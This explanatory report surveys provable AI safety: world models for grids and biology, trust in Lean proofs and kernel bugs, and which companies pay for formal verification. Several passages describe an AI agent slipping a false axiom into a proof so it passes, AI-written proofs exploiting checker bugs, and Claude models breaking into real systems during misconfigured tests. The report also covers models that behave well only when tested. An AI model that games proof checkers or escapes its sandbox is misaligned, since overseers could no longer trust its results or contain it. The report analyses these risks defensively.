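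Learned models can still help developers find faults before anyone spends time on a proof. If a simulated robot drops a crate on a simulated worker, either the robot or the simulation is faulty. Learned models can also suggest dynamics for people to write down and test. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. An engineer can inspect this approximation, and it was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber, which a proof would require.

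So only a small part of the commercial money belongs in *R*, the resources already working on the problem. AMD's $8.2 billion is the price of a company, not a research budget. If 2 percent of Odyssey's $310 million, the fraction assumed in the earlier example, helped with auditable models, it would add about $6 million to *R*.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the whole plan requires more of models than they can provide. Proofs are about symbols, but the AI threats that worry people most involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can describe precisely. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance lander before it went to Mars, but the proof covered only bugs in the code, not the physical landing. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions,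 so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

Biology is far harder to model. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 simulated minutes, while a human body has around 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do its damage. A precise simulation would also require data on the body's starting state. Researchers at Google needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks proofs about the effects of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

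Ammann, a co-author of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, replies that a model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. To show that a temperature never exceeds 50 degrees, one needs only an upper limit on the temperature, not its exact value. For viruses, Ammann suggests that instead of simulating a whole body, which is impossible, one could take on the difficult task of checking each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus enter a cell, it can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the wider defence system built around it is too hard for now.

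On the grid, conservative limits address Dickson's point about starting conditions. The simple theorem holds from any frequency inside the band, so nobody has to measure the exact state of the grid first. But good limits are hard to choose. The theory of Albustami and colleagues restricts how abruptly demand can change. When they derived the restrictions from an ordinary rise in demand, demand could still swing by thousands of times its normal level within 1.5 seconds, which no grid could survive. They therefore assumed that demand stays close to its forecast. Only records of real demand can show whether a limit of 1 percent is loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful.

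An attacker makes this harder. Grid operators can forecast demand because millions of people switch things on and off independently. Someone who had hacked thousands of air conditioners could switch them all on at once, and operators couldn't use past records to estimate how likely that is.

Ammann's second defence is to monitor the system while it runs. If measurements deviate from the model, a simpler and more cautious backup controller takes over. In one version, the main controller may run only while the backup could still return the system to safety, so the proof has to cover only the next couple of steps. On the grid, this would work well if demand drifted slowly from its forecast, but it would not help with the failed power station in the example, because a backup controller with the same 250 megawatts would also lose control of the frequency in 0.8 seconds.

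Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Max Tegmark, argues instead that engineers can design new systems whose safety is provable, so they don't have to prove that existing ones are safe. For a DNA synthesis machine, a board of experts could approve a list of safe sequences, and engineers would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. The experts would still have to judge the biology, but the proof would no longer depend on a model of the human body.

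This is the most convincing reply for the grid. If the operator buys enough batteries to supply 350 megawatts instead of 250, the theorem also covers the loss of the 400-megawatt station. Design also helps with a theoretical objection. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face limits in principle. He also proves that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Engineers can try to avoid the hard cases through their choice of what to build.

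Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then it must be possible to model the world accurately. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to be right about only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The attacker's model also doesn't have to be one that people can read.

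The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ammann recommends the approach for fields with solid science, such as electrical grids, but doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, whose surroundings consist of people and open-ended language. Dickson expects formal verification to keep improving the safety of cars and drones, and to find bugs in software that runs power plants. They differ on how much such narrow uses matter. Ammann thinks securing power, water and transport would greatly reduce the damage a rogue AI system or a criminal could do, while Dickson thinks the worst threats lie elsewhere.

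Dickson's case is strong for anything that depends on how a particular person or body will react. It is much weaker for engineered systems, where the grid results already show that useful guarantees are possible, at least for small networks and short periods.

### Who pays for models that people can audit

Public money pays for much of this work. According to ARIA, its safety programme has £59 million. The programme funds 22 projects on the underlying theory, many of them on mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems. One is "Event Structures as World Models", and another is about the kind of certificate used in the 2023 work on combining controllers. The programme also sought applications in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, though ARIA has since moved its focus from physical systems to cybersecurity. In the United States, the National Science Foundation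 and the Department of Energy supported Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese.

Among non-profits, the best-known effort is LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. It works on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, describe the method behind this idea. The system keeps many candidate theories of the world and weights each by how well it fits the data. Suppose that a theory with a weight of 90 percent gives a planned action on the grid a 0.1 percent chance of causing a blackout, while a theory with a weight of 10 percent makes it 20 percent. The weighted average is about 2 percent:

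$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 0.021$$

Nearly all of this comes from the less likely theory, which a single best model would have left out. A cautious operator might refuse the action for that reason alone. The exact weights usually can't be calculated, so the method trains neural networks to approximate them, and more computing should improve the approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues put such models at level 2, or level 4 if they pass further checks. LawZero's approach could therefore supply candidate theories with realistic estimates of their uncertainty, but someone would still have to audit the theories before a proof could rely on them.

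Industry pays for a lot of modelling that comes closer to what a proof needs. Engineers have built explicit models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Many factories and utilities run digital twins, which are simulations kept up to date with measurements from a particular machine or plant. These companies have equations, data and experienced staff, so more of their spending than of Odyssey's should count towards *R*. But they mostly use their models for simulation, as grid engineers do, and someone else has to pay to turn a good simulation into a model with proven error bounds.

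One explanation for the low spending is that the work has poor prospects. Dickson points out that safety proofs for physical machines would be worth a lot of money even without AI, so if they were at all practical, examples should come to mind immediately. This argument is persuasive for biology, where drug companies would pay well for reliable models of the human body, and experts have spent millions of hours on the problem without getting close.

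The argument is less persuasive for grids. A blackout hurts everyone connected to the grid, but each company bears only part of the cost, so companies may spend less on prevention than it is worth to the public. Formal modelling has also been very slow, though AI is changing that. In 2024 Dickson expected AI to help substantially with modelling only once it was superintelligent, if ever. Two years later, AI agents had translated thousands of CPython's functions into Lean and tested the translations against the originals. A grid can't be tested as freely, because no utility will switch off a power station to test a model, but it continuously produces measurements that a model can be checked against.

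Low spending therefore seems to reflect neglect where people already understand the physics, but a fair judgement of poor prospects where the outcome depends on bodies and minds. A funder could test the first part of this conclusion fairly cheaply by paying a team to extend the grid certificate from 39 connection points to 140 and publish how often real demand breaks the assumption behind it. If a good team with current AI models made no progress in a year, that would be a reason to consider the problem less tractable and spend the money on something else.

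## Assurance: whether a proof can be trusted and applies to the deployed system

Suppose the bank has agreed on a specification and a world model, an AI agent has written a proof that the payment program satisfies them, and Lean has accepted the proof. Before the bank can rely on it, five more things must hold:

1. Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs.
2. The proof uses no axioms (statements taken as true without proof) apart from Lean's standard ones.
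3. An outsider can compile the code and get the same result.
4. The proof is about the program that the bank actually runs.
5. The proof's assumptions stay true while the program is in use.

The theorem's specification must also match what the bank intends. Anyone with a big enough computer can compile the code and list its axioms, and several programs now double-check the kernel. But none of these checks can establish whether the bank's cash machines behave as the model assumes.

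### Compiling a proof and listing its axioms

Buzzard's Xena post of November 2026 lists questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, apart from what the theorem states: whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Nobody had yet answered all of these questions for many of the papers OpenAI released in October, though Buzzard has no reason to expect failures.

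Compiling someone else's proof carries some risk because a Lean file can run code while it compiles, including code that deletes the user's files. Buzzard therefore compiled Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

A proof that compiles today may not compile next year. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website that applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems in the other files now used a harmless standard axiom that the site hadn't listed, although nobody had edited the files. A bank that relies on a proof for ten years must either keep an old version of Lean or pay someone to maintain the proof.

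Other axioms are not harmless. Suppose that somewhere in the bank's code the agent has added this line:

```lean
axiom enough_money (balance amount : Nat) : amount ≤ balance
```

The axiom states that every balance covers every amount, which is false. But with it, the theorem about overdrafts has a one-step proof, whatever the withdrawal program does, and Lean will display its usual blue check marks. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on. A normal Lean proof uses at most three standard axioms. If the list includes `sorryAx`, some part of the proof is missing.

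Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that might be deceptive. The user writes the theorem statement in a separate trusted file. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, checks the data with the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one.

A check mark from Lean is not enough to establish that a proof is valid. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, presents a nonsensical proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The kernel was not at fault; the proof exploited a bug in the Lean function that extracts part of a text. The firm found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

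### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, but it was invalid.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. In Lean, a proof is an expression, the statement it proves is the type of that expression, and the kernel checks the proof by checking that all the types fit. Any expression that escapes this check may therefore give a false proof a way in. The bug concerned nested inductive types, which are data types defined in terms of themselves by way of another type. Here is a harmless example:

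```lean
structure Labelled (label : Nat) (α : Type) where
  value : α

inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | next : Labelled 7 Chain → Chain
```

A chain either stops or continues with another chain, which carries the label 7. To handle this definition, the kernel makes its own copy of `Labelled` for chains. The copy stores only the value, not the label, and the kernel never checked that the label was a number. Someone could put a meaningless expression in place of the number and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that cannot be true. Any statement can be proved from `False`, so the same trick could have "proved" the bank's program correct.

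Lean's front end, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, would have rejected the meaningless label. But metaprograms, which build definitions and proofs automatically, can send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects the suggestion to restrict metaprograms because an attacker could also alter Lean's stored files or memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself.

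On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. De Moura names no genuine theorem that relied on the bug. The bug was still serious because, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, a dishonest proof could exploit it even when the user checked with comparator.

Nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, also wrongly accepted Kumar's proof. Unlike the official kernel, nanoda did check the expression in the position of the label. But Kumar used a week-old version, which accepted the expression because of an unrelated bug in how it handled the fields of a structure. Nanoda's developer had since fixed that bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

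AI is finding such bugs quickly. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes another kernel bug, fixed six days earlier, that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with a specialised cybersecurity AI system and found several more bugs. These could be exploited only through metaprograms, and nanoda caught them all.

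### How much independent checkers help

Suppose each checker has a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of containing an exploitable bug at any given time, and the bugs are independent. An attacker who can tailor a proof to every bug would get past one checker 10 percent of the time, two 1 percent of the time, and five 0.001 percent of the time.

Real checkers are not fully independent. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design. The Lean Language Reference also records a later false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, although lean4lean probably would have rejected it.

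Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. Independent checking also requires a proof assistant to store every proof in full, which uses a lot of memory. Selsam's results, which de Moura reported two days later, partly answer his doubts, since nanoda would have stopped any proof that used those bugs. But Selsam was looking for bugs, and nobody had been relying on a false proof.

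A better answer is a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. Lean has included one, called con-leche, since October 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which all the accepted statements are true. `False` is not true in any model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. On Mathlib, con-leche also executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

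Three things still have to be trusted. One is the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to occur in both languages' compilers to go unnoticed.

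The second is the proof about con-leche. Claude wrote this proof under Breitner's supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked it. Relying on the official kernel here is somewhat circular, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if Claude's proof happened to exploit it. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

The third is set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that this is a modest requirement. Lean's logic can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when standard set theory can, if we add to set theory the assumption that there are infinitely many of a certain kind of very large set. Most statements about programs can be expressed in this form.

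People quickly began using verified checkers. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, those who wanted to confirm it used con-leche.

After the Collatz episode, two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and then take experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Both expect more bugs and more cheating. The one betting that such a proof will appear argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, so models trained on Lean will learn to cheat Lean. The other, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, thinks people can examine a suspicious proof in too many ways for a trick to survive for long. For example, just writing out the bad Collatz definition as ordinary Lean code produces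 an error.

That argument is persuasive for famous theorems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would attract dozens of experts within hours, but a proof about a bank's payment program may have only one reader, who wants to deploy the program. For safety work, routinely checking proofs with several kernels matters more than the community's skill at exposing a fraudulent proof.

### Who pays for Lean and Mathlib

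According to Lean (2026), the software has over 250,000 installations, more than 9,000 code repositories depend on it, and its industrial users include Amazon's AWS, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The companies that build provers for Lean also depend on its kernel and usually on Mathlib.

Philanthropy has paid for much of the shared work. The Lean Focused Research Organization began in 2023 with philanthropic support. In December 2024, Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund with $9.2 million. By September 2025, the fund had awarded $18 million to 29 projects, not all of them on Lean. Those awards equal about 3 percent of the $559 million that Axiom and Harmonic raised from investors.

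Companies contribute mostly through staff and tools. Amazon employs de Moura, who leads Lean's technical development. He is a vice-president at AWS and chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). OpenAI lent Selsam to help with the kernel, and Anthropic's research grants can also support Lean or Mathlib.

These companies have their own reason to want a sound kernel. A prover is trained on whether the kernel accepts its proofs, so if the kernel accepts false ones, training may reward the prover for producing them. The official kernel itself doesn't look neglected, given so much commercial interest and a fix within an hour of the Collatz report.

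But goodwill and luck also helped. Breitner started on con-leche's forerunner at the end of July, while on sabbatical with no assigned work, and spent several weeks on an approach that was too slow before producing a version that worked. If Breitner had spent the summer paragliding as planned, Lean might have had no verified kernel when the Riemann proof appeared.

Much of the remaining work lies outside the kernel. Con-leche checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads. At that rate, a billion lines would take about 11 hours, and people in the Lean community are already proposing libraries of that size. De Moura warns that the present method of exporting a whole project and rechecking it doesn't scale that far. Lean needs a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed. He also wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler, which matters more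 for software than for mathematics because theorems don't have to be run.

A company with a 50-million-line proof has a reason to pay for faster checking, but its competitors would benefit just as much. The specialists behind the bet want funders to support the people who maintain and verify the kernels of Lean and other proof assistants, such as Rocq. Work on export formats or compiler verification probably needs a grant more than another Lean kernel does, since the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, already lists 36.

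### When the running system differs from the proof

A sound proof may not cover the whole deployed system. When a programmer attacked lean-zip, the compression program verified in Lean, the verified code withstood the attack. But the programmer found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, and a way to make lean-zip fail in a part that had no specification.

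Hardware can also differ from its description. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let a program read other programs' secrets by measuring side effects of processors' time-saving shortcuts. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list, in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, that formal proofs gave no protection because the processors did things that people's models of them left out.

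The bank can at least check that it is running the right program. It can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the verified file and refuse to start any file with a different one. Checking is harder when a model runs on another company's computers. Cryptographers can prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights, but one system took around 15 minutes to produce the proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot that answers in seconds.

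Configuration mistakes are probably more common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A proof that the sandbox software enforces its settings would not have helped, because the settings were wrong.

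Detecting the incidents afterwards was also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which found nothing else of similar severity. The specification "this machine has no route to the internet" is easy to write, and automatically checking every sandbox's settings against it before each test would have taken much less work.

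### What a frontier laboratory relies on instead

Leading AI companies justify their models' safety by other means. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight claims that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. These include claims that models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Others concern how well safeguards would limit the damage. The evidence consists of tests, experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, and expert judgement.

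*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". A classifier that works in tests gives little protection if it isn't switched on everywhere, and the guide also mentions a gap in one of the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks that went unnoticed for eleven months.

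Anthropic asked the evaluation group METR to review the misalignment argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

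Such an argument is stronger if its pieces of evidence are independent. As an invented example, suppose the initial chance of hidden misalignment is 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4), and four kinds of evidence each cut the odds to a third. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 324, or about 0.3 percent. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them might produce all four kinds of reassuring evidence. If the last three therefore add nothing to the first, the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or about 8 percent. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

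A track record has a similar weakness. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the reviewers' confidence rested partly on several weeks of the model's use without major incidents. That is evidence about that model, but a more capable successor would need its own track record.

Outsiders also have to take much of this evidence on trust. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anyone can recheck a published proof without trusting the company that wrote it, but Anthropic might also want to keep a proof about its internal systems secret, because the proof would describe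 them. An auditor could recheck such a proof on the company's premises, and would then have to trust only the proof checker and the description of the system, not the company's judgement.

Proofs could replace some of the informal evidence in Anthropic's argument:

| Part of the argument | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | the software offers no way out, and the settings follow the rules | hardware flaws, and harm through permitted actions |
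| Security of the weights | the software guarding them has no flaw of a given type | stolen passwords and dishonest staff |
| Monitors and blocking classifiers | every action passes through them | whether they recognise a dangerous action |
| Review of code changes | a change preserves stated properties | properties that nobody has stated |
| Absence of hidden aims or capabilities | nothing useful for today's large models | the whole claim |
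| Completeness of the threat model | nothing | dangers that nobody has thought of |

So proofs could support much of the case that a misaligned model would be contained, but almost none of the case that the model is not misaligned. Containment is worth proving because METR's main reason for reassurance is that the model isn't capable enough, which will stop being true as models improve. A proof that a sandbox has no way out will still hold as long as its assumptions do. But a more capable model will also be better at finding a false assumption, such as an undocumented quirk of the processor or a cable plugged into the wrong port, so someone has to keep testing the assumptions for as long as the system runs.

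## When private buyers pay for proof and when they do not

The case for more safety funding depends on the claim that few buyers pay for specifications, world models and assurance. Some companies do pay for proofs about real systems. Intel began in the 1990s, and Amazon, Airbus and a cryptocurrency exchange have done so too. But their circumstances differ from those in most of AI safety in ways that economists can describe fairly precisely.

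### Three reasons why buyers pay too little

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a proof would cost the bank £500,000 and lower the chance of a £100 million disaster by two percentage points (invented numbers). On average it would prevent £2 million of losses, so it is worth having. But the bank has a financial reason to buy it only if

$$\Delta q \times \sigma \times L > C$$

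where Δ*q* is the fall in probability, *L* is the total loss, *σ* is the share of the loss that the bank itself would bear, and *C* is the cost of the proof. If the law makes the bank refund half of the loss, the proof saves it £1 million on average and is a good purchase. If the bank would bear only a tenth, the proof saves it £200,000 and isn't worth buying.

A public good is something that anyone can use without leaving less for others. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same open-source library, and a £500,000 proof would save each of them £5,000. Together they would save £5 million, but no single company has a reason to pay for the proof, and each would rather wait for another to do it.

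Buyers may also be unable to judge the quality of what they are buying. Suppose two firms offer the bank "verified" payment software. One has proved that every payment produces the right balances, and the other has proved only that the program never crashes. A bank whose staff can't read specifications will probably choose the cheaper one, so firms have little reason to attempt the harder proof.

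These problems affect proofs, specifications and world models differently:

| | Harm to outsiders | Free use by others | Hidden quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | depends on what the program controls | serious for open-source code, minor for private code | minor, since a kernel can check validity |
| Specification | serious if it protects people other than the buyer | serious for shared standards, minor for one company's policies | serious, since somebody has to read and understand it |
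| World model | serious for power grids and diseases | serious for general science, minor for one company's software | very serious, since an error may stay invisible until a rare event |

### Intel and the division error

In 1994 Intel had to bear a loss that had at first fallen on its customers. Its Pentium processor divided numbers using a table of 2,048 entries, five of which held 0 instead of 2. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a history of the bug, reports that about one in 9 billion values gave a wrong result. At that rate, someone who made a million random divisions a day would meet the error about once in 25 years. Intel's testers found the bug in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design.

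In October a mathematics professor noticed that three Pentium computers gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441. Intel agreed to replace chips only for customers who could convince an Intel engineer that they needed the accuracy. Then CNN covered the story, and on 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. A week later Intel offered everyone a replacement, which cost it $475 million. Publicity and one large buyer had raised Intel's *σ* from near zero to nearly one in about two months.

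Harrison, an Intel engineer, gives his view of what followed in *Floating-point verification*. Formal verification became common in the hardware industry but remained confined to a few niches in software, partly because nobody can patch a chip once it is in a customer's computer. Chip designs are also more modular than most software, and tools can automate more of the proofs. Intel also had an international standard that almost completely defined the correct result of a division, so its engineers could start proving without a long argument about what counts as correct.

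By 2009 Intel was using proof in place of much of its testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes the verification of the part of the chip that carries out calculations. This part handles over 2,700 kinds of internal instruction, and a single instruction can have 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs. The work took about 20 person-years, as much as seL4, but the team was only slightly larger than a normal testing team. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chips, fewer than in any other major part of the design. One was missed because the specification was incomplete, another was in logic that the team had not yet verified, and the third occurred because the part correctly followed a protocol that was itself wrong.

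If a person-year costs $200,000 (an invented figure), the whole effort cost $4 million. It would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another $475 million loss by a little under one percentage point. *Chips with Confidence* (2016), a presentation about verification at Intel, cites a 2003 analysis that put the cost of a similar error at $12 billion, because Intel was by then selling many more chips. For a loss that large, lowering the chance by one in 3,000 would be enough.

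### Amazon's cloud services

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents computers and storage to other companies. Whenever someone tries to read or change a customer's data, a program called the authorization engine decides whether to allow it. More than 200 services together call this engine a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon spent four years replacing the engine with a verified version.

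Many of the requirements were short. For example, the engine must refuse a request if any policy denies it, even if other policies allow it. The hard part was making the new engine behave exactly like the old one, including in cases that nobody had documented. The team worked out a specification from the old code and manuals, and proved that it had 52 properties they expected. They then ran both engines on real requests for a year, which exposed corner cases that the specification had missed. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> requests.

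The finished engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny code and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines describe how the surrounding Java libraries behave, which amounts to a small world model. Only about a third of the effort went into specification, code and proof, while another third went into a compiler that produces readable Java code and the rest into testing. Amazon therefore paid for every part of provable safety, though the "world" it modeled was other software.

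The returns went beyond security. Chakarov and colleagues report that the new engine is three times as fast as the old one, because engineers could try bold optimisations and let the verifier catch mistakes. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* puts the gain at only 50 percent, so its size is uncertain. The same post describes a storage system that engineers used to update about once a quarter, for fear of breaking it. With a formal specification, they could update it every month or two. For a company like Amazon, such gains may justify the expense even if the proof never prevents a disaster.

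Even so, Amazon uses full proofs sparingly. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe cheaper methods, including fuzzing, simulated failures and automatic exploration of a design's possible states. They consider proof worth the investment for critical security boundaries, such as authorization and the separation of customers who share a machine.

Amazon now sells a verified version of this second boundary. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi announced in June 2026 that the engine was available on all machines with Amazon's newest processor. It keeps virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the same hardware, from reading or changing each other's data. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, which cover creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine, but not yet the handling of attached devices.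 The guarantee assumes that the hardware and the compiler are correct.

SecurityBrief Asia reports that Amazon is making isolation a more visible selling point as customers move sensitive work to shared machines. These customers can't judge the quality of the isolation themselves. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which would solve much of this problem if the inspectors also read the specification closely. An AI laboratory that runs its agents on such machines benefits too, so a safety grant to verify the same isolation again would add little.

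### Aviation and the value of accepted evidence

Airline passengers cannot inspect flight software, and a crash can also kill people on the ground. Regulators therefore require evidence that the software is safe. In the United States, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises an industry standard, DO-178, as one acceptable way to provide that evidence. Manufacturers may use another method, but those that choose DO-178 must follow all applicable parts of it.

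According to the presentation *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), the previous version of the standard treated formal methods only as an "alternative method". The presentation lists growing discomfort with the limits of testing as one of the likely reasons for a change, as aircraft software had become more complex. Since December 2011 the standard has had a formal methods supplement, which the FAA also recognises.

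The supplement lets manufacturers replace some required tests with proofs. Moy and Ledinot report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that this was cost-effective for both Airbus and Dassault, because it saved time on work that has to be repeated whenever the software changes. As an invented example, suppose that testing a component takes 10 days for every version, while a proof takes 40 days for the first version and 2 days for each later one. By the fourth revision, testing would have taken 50 days and proof 48. An aircraft stays in service for decades, so its software may go through many more revisions.

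Companies adopted proof where it was cheaper, even though regulators did not make it compulsory. Regulators required evidence of some kind and agreed to count proof toward that requirement. If proof had not counted, Airbus would have had to pay for both the proofs and the tests.

### Curve, Sequent and the price of a compiler bug

Smart contracts hold money directly, so an error in one can cost its users millions within minutes. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) describes how one such loss led to the startup Sequent. In 2021 Charles Cooper accidentally introduced a flaw into the compiler for Vyper, a programming language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In July 2023 attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. A former Google DeepMind safety researcher offered to help prove the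 compiler correct, and the work grew into Sequent, which Cooper now runs.

Curve is Sequent's first paying customer. Engineers state a safety rule in plain language, an AI system searches for a proof, and the proof assistant HOL4 checks it. For one type of Curve pool (shared deposits that customers trade against), Sequent has proved that no sequence of actions lets a user take more than a set limit from the depositors. When Curve changes the code, Sequent can prove the limit again. But a proof about a pool's source code alone would not have stopped the 2023 attack, because the flaw was in the compiler.

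This is an unusually favourable setting for formal proof, because the requirement fits in a sentence and a contract interacts mostly with other programs whose rules are published. Curve also needs depositors to trust it, so it suffers when they lose money. Yet one customer is weak evidence of a market. The $2.2 million came from investors, as did the much larger round that Kim reported for the verification company &Truth. Investors are betting that buyers will appear, so their money doesn't show that buyers already exist.

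Proofs about shared infrastructure are harder to sell. In June 2026 the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash disclosed a flaw that could have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins. All Zcash coins were then worth about $8 billion. The flaw had survived four years of testing and audits, according to Axiom, a blockchain company (not the prover startup of the same name). Every holder was exposed, but no single holder had much reason to pay for a proof.

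The Ethereum Foundation fills part of this gap for the Ethereum community. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) verifies cryptographic code as part of one of the foundation's projects. Commercial provers, including Harmonic's Aristotle, produced the proofs, while shared specification libraries supplied the mathematical definitions to prove against. The commercial provers complemented noncommercial work on specifications, as we would expect if the case for more safety funding is right.

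### What the paying buyers have in common

Intel, Amazon and Curve would each bear a large part of the loss if their product failed. Airbus and Dassault had to produce evidence anyway. In all these projects, people could agree on what the system should do because a standard, an older program or a single sentence already described it. Most buyers also reuse their proofs. Intel reran its proofs weekly as the design changed, and Amazon reruns its own after each optimisation, so the initial cost is spread over many versions.

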